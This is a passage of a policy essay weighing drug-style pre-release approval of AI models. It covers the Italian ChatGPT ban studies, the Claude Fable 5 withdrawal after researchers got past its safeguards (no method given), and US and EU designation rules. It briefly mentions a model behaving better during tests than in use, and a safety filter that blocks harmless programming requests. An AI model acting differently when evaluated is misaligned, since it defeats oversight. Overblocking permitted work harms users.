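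An approved drug contains the same molecule in every tablet, but an AI model can change after it is tested. Customers can train it further on their own data or connect it to software that lets it act without supervision, either of which might make it more dangerous. Evidence is also harder to combine. Reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug add up, but a report about one version of a model may not apply to the next. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, the critics' 2023 essay, warned that developers update some systems every day, which would make many audits obsolete before they were finished. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after "substantial modifications," which leaves officials to decide what is substantial. Their definition would have to cover dangerous changes without overwhelming them with trivial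 updates. This problem is serious but perhaps not fatal, since legislators also had to invent the legal category of a "new drug."

A model can also be dangerous before its release. An abandoned drug is harmless on the shelf, but thieves can copy an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before they train one. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill described in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), would require a government permit for work on "advanced" AI. A refusal to allow training would be even harder to judge than a refusal to allow release, because there would be no model to test.

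The analogy is also weak on estimating harm. Drug reviewers mostly know what to look for. They can measure liver damage, for example, and know roughly how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with AI, experts may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and that some harms may not have occurred to anyone.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with Congress that would limit the grounds on which the government could block a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the only grounds would be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The foreseeable damage would have to exceed $1 billion, or more than 50 people would have to be at risk of death or serious injury. The bill defines which harms count but doesn't help an official work out whether a particular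 model will cause one, and the law firm notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

Lyons treats this ignorance as a reason not to require approval, but it weakens the arguments on both sides. If nobody can estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, an official can't justify keeping it off the market, its developer can't justify releasing it, and a critic can't show that the official is too cautious. Carpenter and Ezell sensibly warn officials not to choose the strictest possible rule just because somebody can imagine the end of the world.

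The benefits may be even harder to estimate than the harms. A drug company claims that its product treats a particular disease, and a trial checks the claim. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose models seldom claim anything so specific. An official might then have test scores for the danger but only sales material for the benefit. Even if she did not fear blame, she could easily give the benefit too little weight because nobody had measured it. Libnanews' *AI* reports that Hinton wants companies to submit evidence on both. This would help as long as officials remembered that the companies had written it.

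Patients mostly bear the risks of the drugs they take, while an AI model can harm people who never chose to use it. Even lawful uses can do this, as when employers, banks and police forces use AI on people who had no say in it. The harm can also cross borders, so a country that carefully reviews its own models may still suffer from one released elsewhere. This spread of harm strengthens the case for review but limits what any one country's review can achieve. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common international rules matter much more for AI than for drugs. But countries won't necessarily compete to have the loosest rules. European drug regulation, for example, was once more lenient than American regulation and became stricter.

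The analogy is probably weakest for testing. Drug trials give the drug to people who have the disease, which is close to how doctors will use it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticizes pre-release review of AI for looking at how systems perform on tests instead of what they do in the world. Carpenter and Ezell explain several ways test performance can differ from behavior in use. Testers look for dangers they have already thought of, much as the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis left out a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which makes it look more capable than it is and could lead to over-designation. Unlike a molecule, it may also behave better during a test than in use, which could lead to wrongful release.

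Drug regulators compensate for the limits of trials by monitoring drugs after approval, but this works less well than critics of AI review might suppose. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI agency that relied on companies to report problems after release would need some way to make them do so.

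Enforcement looks more promising, at least for now. Selling a drug in secret is hard, partly because insurers won't pay for it. Training a leading AI model in secret is also hard, because it takes an enormous amount of computing power in large data centers, which only a few companies can afford. If training became much cheaper, this advantage would disappear.

### Who complains about a refusal

These differences suggest that an AI agency would make more mistakes than the FDA, but not that most of those mistakes would be needless restrictions. To conclude that, the critics must also assume that the people who lose from a refusal stay silent. This is often true of patients in drug regulation, but much less true of AI companies and their customers.

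The reaction to Hassett shows the difference. He had not refused anyone or announced a rule, but within about a day the industry had won a public reassurance from the president's chief of staff. In the release threshold, *b* is the blame for each unit of lost benefit, and AI officials should expect it to be fairly high. The industry is also well organized. Javorsky reports that the number of groups lobbying on AI in Washington rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023.

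But drug companies also lobby heavily. They spent $382 million in a single year, more than any other industry, so heavy lobbying can coexist with a cautious regulator. The bigger difference may be in what customers know. A patient usually hasn't heard of a drug that is stuck in review, whereas thousands of businesses know what they are waiting for once an AI developer announces a model and publishes its test scores. Some losses would still be invisible. If criminals broke into a hospital's network through a weakness that a delayed model would have found, hardly anyone would blame the delay.

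Even with drugs, we can't assume that people harmed by delayed approval will stay silent. The critics themselves cite the AIDS protest of 1988 in their essay. Javorsky gives a more recent example of the FDA seeming too lenient. In 2020, the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether a study supported the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and none said yes. It approved the drug anyway the following year, and a congressional investigation later found that it had worked too closely with the manufacturer.

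AI companies don't all want less regulation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research, wants a new body to vet the most capable models before release, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. It would be patterned on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers, and AI companies would fund it. Lyons suspects that large companies welcome such rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't fit every proposal. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, so most startups would be exempt.

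Anthropic's draft bill accepts outside evaluation, but the government could stop a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic, which would have to obey the regulator, has drafted the limits of the regulator's power. Under this design, the agency would find it easier to clear a model than to block one, so if it erred, it would probably err by allowing the release of a model it should have blocked.

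Pressure from voters could push the other way. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. Some of those voters were presumably thinking of electricity bills, but lawmakers now have more reason to hold hearings on harmful releases. Representative Pramila Jayapal has already proposed requiring a public charter for AI companies and federal approval for high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If this continues, *a* will rise along with *b*, and it is very unclear which will be larger.

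### What a month of delay costs

The critics are right that delay has a cost, but they tend to count the whole benefit of AI. What people lose is the improvement over the best thing they could use in the meantime:

cost of delay = (daily benefit of the new product − daily benefit of the best substitute) × days of delay.

Suppose a disease kills everyone within weeks if untreated, 1,000 people get it each month, and a new drug would save half of them. If there is no other treatment, delaying the drug by a month results in 500 more deaths. If an older drug already saves 45%, the same delay results in 50 more.

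AI customers usually resemble the patients who have the older drug. Suppose that a million of them each get $10 a day of benefit from the best model on the market and would get $11 from a new one. A 30-day delay costs them $30 million in total. Counting the new model's full benefit would give $330 million, which is eleven times too much. Existing models can already handle many of the uses that the critics list, such as translating medical records.

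Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability, which gives a rough estimate of the improvement. The best score has lately risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so a 30-day delay leaves the public about 1.2 points behind where it would have been. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model and possibly 30 more, and the full 60 days would double the gap to about 2.4 points. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That limits the delay indecision can cause, but it also means that an official who did nothing would be releasing the model, much as under the 1938 drug law.

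Developers have more to lose from a review than their customers do. The median lead at the front of the field lasts about seven weeks, so a 30-day review could use up about 60% of it, and a 60-day review all of it. This helps explain why the industry reacts so strongly to the idea. But when one company loses its lead, a competitor gains most of the sales, and customers get a model that is nearly as good. If every leading developer had to go through the same review, none would lose ground to the others, although they might to foreign companies. A developer's loss is therefore a poor measure of the public's loss, unlike a dying patient's loss from a delayed drug, which no one else's gain offsets.

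The figure of 1.2 points is too low in several situations. Progress comes in jumps, so a new model might be 5 points ahead of anything else available, and its customers would go without those 5 points for 30 days. Three such models a year would still produce an average loss of 1.2 points, but the loss would fall on the people who needed those models during those months.

An index score also doesn't measure value. A model that scores only slightly higher might be able to do something no earlier model could, and for that task it has no substitute. If only the new model can find the weakness in the hospital's network, and attackers exploit it during the review, the hospital is in the same position as the patient with no other treatment. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gives more direct evidence of what customers lose than the index does.

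The calculation also counts delay only from when the official receives the model. If developers had to spend six months preparing evidence first, the delay would be about seven months and the loss more than 8 points. Some developers might abandon a model instead of paying for the tests, and customers would go without the improvement until somebody else supplied it.

Delays can also compound. If developers release each model a month late, the public stays 1.2 points behind and falls no further. But suppose a new generation takes four months to build and developers wait for approval before starting the next. Each cycle then takes five months, and progress slows from 15 points a year to 12. After three years, the best model would be 9 points behind where it would otherwise have been. However, developers can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, so a review that blocks only the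 release should slow them much less than requiring a permit to train would.

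## What was measured when AI models were withdrawn

In two cases, a government order led a developer to switch off an AI model that people were already using. Italians lost ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023, and customers everywhere lost Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Researchers have measured the effects of the Italian shutdown in several ways, because they could compare Italy with neighboring countries where programmers and companies kept ChatGPT.

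On March 30, 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault had let some ChatGPT users see other people's conversations and personal details. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates the objections behind the order, which included false information about real people and the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the model. OpenAI responded by blocking all Italian users and offering to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI restored access on April 28.

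### Programmers without ChatGPT

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of its users' activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used these records to follow more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They concluded that Italy's ban on ChatGPT cut Italian programmers' output by about 50% in its first two working days.

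Kreitmeir and Raschky measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed a company or other organization, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, from its usual level of about 2.4%. The sample had roughly 960 such Italians, so the ban stopped about 12 of them from publishing a release on each of the two days. Allowing for sampling error, the fall could have been anything from 9% to 91%. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in three broader measures of the same people's activity, or in any measure for users without an organization. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three working days.

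They suspected that programmers had spent those two days looking for a way around the ban. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than expected from the pattern in other EU countries. The gap faded over the next three days. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, was about 9% higher that week. Many Italians apparently looked for a way back to ChatGPT, and they seem to have found one soon, since the searches faded.

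The 50% figure no longer represents the view of Kreitmeir and Raschky, who replaced the earlier paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a study of more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four during it. This time they measured whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, and they found no significant change overall. Their data rule out a fall of more than about 4% in the chance of such work. However, Italian users' daily chance of resolving a reported bug or request fell by about a third.

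Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work rose by about 8%, though the evidence is fairly weak, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. The gain peaked on the second day and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's mistakes may have been holding these programmers back. They cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They still warn that bans like Italy's have drawbacks for society, which is a stronger conclusion than their overall result supports.

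Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, output fell by 15.2%, and there is weak evidence that it was still about 8% below normal in the month after access returned. More experienced programmers' output did not change significantly, but those with intermediate experience took up 15% fewer new programming languages.

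| Study | Comparison countries | Period studied during the ban | Measure | Change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | First two working days | Whether a user published a release that day | Down about 50%, only for users with an organization |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | Whether a user did any productive work that day | No significant change |
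| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | All four weeks | Number of code contributions a week | Down 6.4% |

The studies may differ partly because beginners gained for a few days from avoiding ChatGPT's mistakes, then lost over the month as harder problems piled up. That can't be the full explanation, because Bonabi and colleagues found about the same overall loss in the first week alone. The two teams also defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky included everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half of their sample.

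The teams even disagree about which alternatives Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that two rival chatbots, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that neither had yet reached Europe. Programmers could still pay for GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, but the loss was similar whether or not Copilot supported the programming language, so few people seem to have switched to it.

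Bonabi and colleagues also argue that VPNs hardly affected their result because few people would have set one up in the first week, but the search data suggest otherwise. If many Italians were back on ChatGPT within days, 6.4% is an underestimate of the effect of a ban that people couldn't get around.

The longer study is probably the better guide to the effect of a month without ChatGPT. Italian programmers in its sample normally made about six code contributions a week each, so a fall of 6.4% means each lost one and a half contributions over the whole ban. If contributions are a fair measure of work, that is a little more than one working day per programmer. Their output returned to normal after the ban but not above it, so they don't seem to have made up the lost work within a month.

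### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, report a much larger loss. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 other European companies of similar size, profitability and industry. In information and professional services, the industries whose work ChatGPT could do most of, shares of Italian companies returned about 9% less during the ban than the comparison implied. New and small companies also did worse than old and large ones. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

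A month without ChatGPT can't have reduced these companies' profits nearly enough to explain this. If a company's shares are worth 15 years of its profits, a 9% fall equals about 16 months of profit, while losing a whole month's profit would justify a fall of only 0.6%. Investors must have been reacting to something they expected to last, or to something other than the ban.

The share prices also did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban had shaken investors' confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. If so, even a short restriction can be expensive, because companies and investors plan for the next one. But other bad news about Italian technology companies in April 2023 would produce the same pattern. Bertomeu and colleagues found that these shares had not dropped in the same way when a rating agency became more pessimistic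 about Italy's debt in 2022. That makes general worry about the Italian economy a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out other news about these companies.

Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares analysts who followed the same company. Those based in Italy became about 11 percentage points less likely than foreign ones to issue a profit forecast for it in a given month. News about the company would have affected both groups, while the ban affected only those in Italy. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on this result. It also reports that forecasts became less accurate, and that the effects were stronger among analysts who appeared, from their earlier reports, to have used AI. People who trade shares lost useful information, but this is much less serious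 than patients going without a medicine.

### Who complained about the Italian ban

Complaints began almost immediately. On April 2, the lawyer Carlo Blengino pointed out on a mailing list that the Garante's president had acted alone because the matter was supposedly too urgent to convene the board, and that the order did not explain the urgency (quoted in Benedetto, 2023). Programmers were already complaining online that they had lost part of their daily routine. By April 4, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini had called ChatGPT "a work tool" for young people and companies and warned that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe.

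The people who lost access knew what they had lost and whom to blame, and one of the country's most powerful politicians took their side within five days. This reaction was very different from the silence that critics of the FDA describe. In the formula for the release threshold, the official's blame for lost benefits, *b*, was clearly well above zero.

The Garante's board ratified the president's order on April 8, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante then gave OpenAI until April 30 to meet a list of conditions, according to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*. OpenAI added an age check and let people object to the use of their data in training. French, Spanish and German authorities opened their own investigations that April, which suggests they did not consider the order a mistake.

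In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which suspended the fine in March 2025 and struck it down a year later (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). This was an embarrassing defeat for the Garante, but the court did not rule on the ban. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, it ruled only on jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken data protection law.

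The studies can't show whether the ban was a needless restriction, because they measured only what Italians lost. Nobody seems to have quantified the privacy violations it prevented or the age check's benefit to children. Lost benefits were easier to count than averted harm, the reverse of the usual imbalance. Some of the ban's value also came from the concessions OpenAI made, which outlasted it. Assessing the ban fairly would require asking whether the Garante could have won those concessions just as quickly with a deadline and a threatened fine.

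### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the second withdrawal. Unless another source is named, the details below are Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in making its model look safe.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, and added extra safeguards to Fable 5 to stop the public from using those abilities. The safeguards include filters, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking.

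Amazon researchers then reported a way past the safeguards. The method had led Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government placed both models under export controls on June 12. The controls barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access, even if they lived in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

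As in Italy, the order's effect was broader than its terms. OpenAI blocked all of Italy after the Garante restricted the use of personal data, and Americans also lost the model when their government restricted access by foreigners. An official who expects to be blamed for lost benefits may therefore find it easier to issue such an order, because it is the company that cuts off access for everyone.

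Anthropic tested less capable models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It says many of them could find the same weaknesses, and all eight it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. In its view, the gap let through only routine defensive work that its filters had been blocking as a precaution. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

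Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

### The government's reasons

Anthropic says what prompted the order but not how officials weighed the danger against the loss to users. The Cato Institute, writing after Fable 5 returned, complains that the public never learned what had made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. It says the government relied on "verbal evidence" and issued the order without a report of any expert evaluation. Cato also objects that officials used export controls for this purpose, which nobody had expected, even though the White House had presented its June executive order on AI as voluntary.

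Cato has published some of the harshest criticism of the FDA and opposes drug-style approval for AI, yet it calls the informal process "somehow worse than a formal licensing process." It says a formal system would at least require officials to publish their reasons and allow companies to appeal. This is a good argument. The Garante gave little explanation for its urgency, but it published its objections to ChatGPT, so everyone could see what OpenAI had to fix. Officials may have had to keep Amazon's method secret until Anthropic closed the gap, but they could still have published the standard they were applying.

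Cato is less persuasive when it concludes that companies that refuse the government's tests will probably face retaliation, because Anthropic had not refused. Anthropic says it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks, and Cato itself reports the company's claim that officials had tested the model and assured the company that it was safe. The case fits better with officials changing their minds after an alarming report, though outsiders cannot be sure without knowing their reasons.

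Anthropic's response was mild. It called the outcome constructive, thanked its users for their patience, and promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for research. It also asked for clear rules that apply equally to all leading developers. Like the drug companies that Carpenter and Ezell describe, Anthropic may have wanted to stay on good terms with its regulator. If so, a developer's public complaints are a poor measure of how much a restriction harms it. By this account, the officials also gained more cooperation than they had before.

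### Was the restriction needless?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the gap in Fable 5's safeguards gave criminals almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Withdrawing the model would then have been a needless restriction, preventing little harm while taking away all its other uses. But finding a weakness is much easier for someone who knows roughly where it is, and Anthropic doesn't explain how much guidance it gave the weaker models or how many attempts they needed. CAISI reportedly praised the safeguards, but even very strong safeguards can have one serious gap.

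In a fair test, independent researchers would give Fable 5 and the older models the same tasks with the same hints. They would also try to get more dangerous help through the same gap, because Amazon's report shows only what its researchers got, not everything a determined criminal could have obtained. Anthropic's records of the three days before the withdrawal might show whether anyone tried.

Even then, the order might have been reasonable given what officials knew on June 12. Suppose that Fable 5 would have been useful for a year, so that a 19-day pause cost about 5% of its benefit. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a benefit of 10 and a harm of 90, the pause costs about 0.52 if the gap is harmless. If the gap is dangerous and the pause allows Anthropic to close it before any harm occurs, the pause is worthwhile when

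90*p* > 0.52(1 − *p*),

which is true for any *p* above about 0.6%. An official could reasonably have put the danger higher than that after reading an alarming report about a new model.

This calculation assumes that all the harm would have happened unless officials withdrew the model immediately. If Anthropic could have closed the gap just as fast with Fable 5 still online, the pause prevented only 19 days' worth of harm. If the harm is spread evenly over the year, that is about 5% of 90, and the threshold rises to 10%, the same as for an ordinary release decision. So the case for the order depends heavily on how quickly criminals could have used the gap and whether the damage would have been reversible. The government's written reasons would help outsiders judge whether officials considered these questions.

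The loss to users also needs measuring. They could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between the two models. Anthropic's account gives no figure for this loss. The company could compare how often customers finished similar tasks with each model, or researchers could ask customers directly. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) offers one method. Knowledge workers went without AI language models for four days, kept diaries and then gave interviews.

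Some of the loss continued after July 1. Anthropic admits that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so these users briefly lose access to Fable 5, as everyone did during the withdrawal. If the filter diverted an extra 5% of requests, the loss after 380 days would equal that of the 19-day withdrawal. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual rate. This needless restriction is more visible than a delayed drug because Fable 5 notifies users when it blocks a request, and they can complain.

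### What short withdrawals leave out

These two cases could make restriction look either more or less harmful than it usually is. A sudden withdrawal interrupts work in progress and sends people looking for substitutes, which wouldn't happen if they had never had the model. But a short withdrawal ends before people give up on projects or companies change their plans. ChatGPT was four months old when Italians lost it, and Fable 5's customers had used it for three days, so neither group had had much time to discover what the model was good for.

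The Fable 5 withdrawal is also harder to study than the Italian ban, because no country kept the model. Researchers would have to compare customers who had relied on it heavily with those who hadn't, and these groups probably differed in other ways.

Both cases came to public attention because officials acted against a product that people were using. In each case, officials issued the order days after a specific alarm, and the restriction ended once the company had made changes. Many other alarms may have led to no restriction, so these cases can't show how often officials overreact.

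A model that officials stop before release has no users to interrupt and no records of use. The closest comparison may be the late arrival of Bard and Claude in Europe. Both launched elsewhere a few weeks before the Italian ban. Bard reached Europe in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, according to Bonabi and colleagues. Their developers chose when to launch, so regulation may not explain all of the delay, and Europeans had ChatGPT in the meantime. But Europeans waited about four months for Bard and fourteen for Claude, far longer than Italians went without ChatGPT, and there was no particular day when they could notice something was missing.

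## How governments have classified AI models so far

In both of those withdrawals, officials reacted to a sudden alarm. The United States and the European Union also have standing rules for deciding which AI models count as dangerous, and these are a better test of the critics' prediction. If officials fear blame for a harmful release more than for a needless restriction, we would expect them to classify too many models as dangerous. There is little sign of this so far, although the American government has kept its decisions so secret that outsiders cannot count its mistakes.

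### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order directs security agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack and to set the level above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA, which protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones, designates these models after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on computer security.

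A participating developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer gives officials access to it for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The developer also helps officials choose "trusted partners," such as banks and power grid operators, that get the model early so they can strengthen their defenses.

These provisions are voluntary, and the order rules out using them to create a licensing requirement. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't rely on it to challenge a designation.

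Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. The public gets the model only after a further period of partner access, and the order sets no limit on that period. If it lasted two weeks, public release could be delayed by about six weeks in total, unless the developer used the time for testing it would have done anyway.

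The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The American AI Security Act would close this gap, since its reviews would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk.

Blame aside, the NSA may have a reason to designate too many models, because each designation gives it early access to a model that is unusually good at hacking, which is valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. The order allows for limits on how officials use the models, but outsiders don't know what those limits are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors, whether the NSA designates too many models or too few.

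### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details with developers. The officials finished on time and went over the result with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others at the White House on August 4, but decided not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

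Some of the framework's contents leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, summarizes reports by the news site Axios. According to those reports, a covered model is a closed model (one whose files the developer keeps to itself) with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. The framework doesn't clearly define "advanced." During the review, the model is kept in a secure environment, the developer's employees have only restricted access, and officials from several parts of the administration examine it.

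If these reports are accurate, the framework is strict in one respect but lenient toward open models, whose files anyone can download. It exempts them even though their releases would be the hardest to correct. The reason may be practical, since it would be difficult to restrict an open model to trusted partners for long.

The restriction on employees, by contrast, could make a review slow development more than it appears to. A developer that can't use its new model freely for 30 days also can't use it to help build the next one, so the delays could compound.

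Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework on August 7 and sued them on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" and says companies left out of it can't find out why. The group said it wanted to know only the rules of the process, the participants and the legal authority, not the secret tests. An official had told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," which suggests the framework itself was not a state secret.

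On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list that the government supplied instead: the seven-page framework, dated July 31, a seven-page draft of the executive order, and 28 emails and letters totaling 46 pages. Officials withheld the framework partly on the ground that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security." That legal exemption covers only classified information, which appears to conflict with the official's remark in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the refusal was lawful.

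The 28 messages on the list, dated June 25 to September 17, told AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. Officials were therefore choosing partners five weeks before they had finished the framework. The list doesn't show how many models the messages concerned, so they could all be about one model or each about a different one. It also doesn't show how many models officials examined and decided not to designate. Without both numbers, nobody can work out how often the NSA designates a model, let alone how often it is wrong.

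This secrecy also affects officials' incentives, because it hides wrongly cleared models better than wrongly designated ones. A developer knows when officials have designated its model and can complain, but the public doesn't know which models they examined and cleared. By Leaver's reasoning about uneven exposure, the NSA's director has more to fear from designating too many models than too few.

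### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government was already influencing releases while it worked on the framework. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, according to Protect Democracy. OpenAI released them to the public on July 9. No order or test results were made public, so outsiders can't tell what worried officials or whether the partners found anything that needed fixing.

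The public lost little from the delay. At the recent rate of progress, Epoch AI's index rises about half a point in 13 days, much less than the difference between one generation of models and the next. The partners lost nothing, since they already had the models, and criminals could no longer use any weakness the partners repaired in that time.

How much the head start helped depends on how fast organizations can act. A software company can write a fix within days, but a hospital may take months to install it. A two-week head start would protect the best-run organizations and leave many others exposed on July 9. If the restriction was mainly meant to provide that head start, it may have been too short rather than needless.

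Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, is more worried about the procedure. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she points out that nobody knew when the clock had started, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when time ran out. Officials could have used the same freedom to hold the models back for six months. They didn't that time, but customers planning around the next model can't count on them to act the same way again.

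Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, apparently without any dispute. In the publicly known cases, the longest restriction was the 19 days for Fable 5, and the government hasn't permanently refused any model. This record is very mild compared with drug approval, but it could be incomplete, because a developer that dropped a risky feature or postponed a launch to please officials would probably not announce it.

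The program may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think participation could become close to mandatory, since a developer that stays out risks harming its reputation and drawing closer attention from security officials. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, goes further and calls the program a de facto licensing system. That seems too strong for now, because officials can't refuse permission as they could with a license, and developers can still say no to them. But OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 only two weeks after the government forced Fable 5 off the market, and that example probably played some part.

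### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. No official has to judge whether the model is dangerous, so fear of blame can hardly influence an individual decision, although it could have influenced where legislators set the threshold. De Mooy notes that most American proposals set it ten times higher, at 10^26.

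The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the designation stands. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer of such a model can ask for a new assessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

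Epoch AI estimated in mid-2025 that developers around the world had trained more than 30 models above the threshold. The number must be higher now, but it remains an estimate because many developers don't disclose how much computing they use. There seems to be no public case of a developer persuading the Commission that its model should be exempt.

That doesn't prove the designations are right. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so developers have had little time or reason to contest a designation. Winning could also embarrass a developer, which would have to convince officials that the model it had just spent tens of millions of dollars training was not among the most capable, while telling customers that it was.

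Training compute is also a crude measure. Its advantages are that developers know the figure before training ends and officials can't adjust it to favor a company. But De Mooy explains that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and that additional training that takes little compute can make a model much more capable without pushing it over the threshold. The threshold also covers any new model about as large as GPT-4, a 2023 model that today's leading models far surpass. The rule therefore probably covers many models that add almost no danger beyond what existing models already pose, while missing some small models that do add danger.

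Whether this is over-designation depends on what a designation requires. In Europe, the developer of a designated model must test it for serious dangers, reduce any risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The designation itself doesn't stop a release. The Commission can order a withdrawal, but only as a further step.

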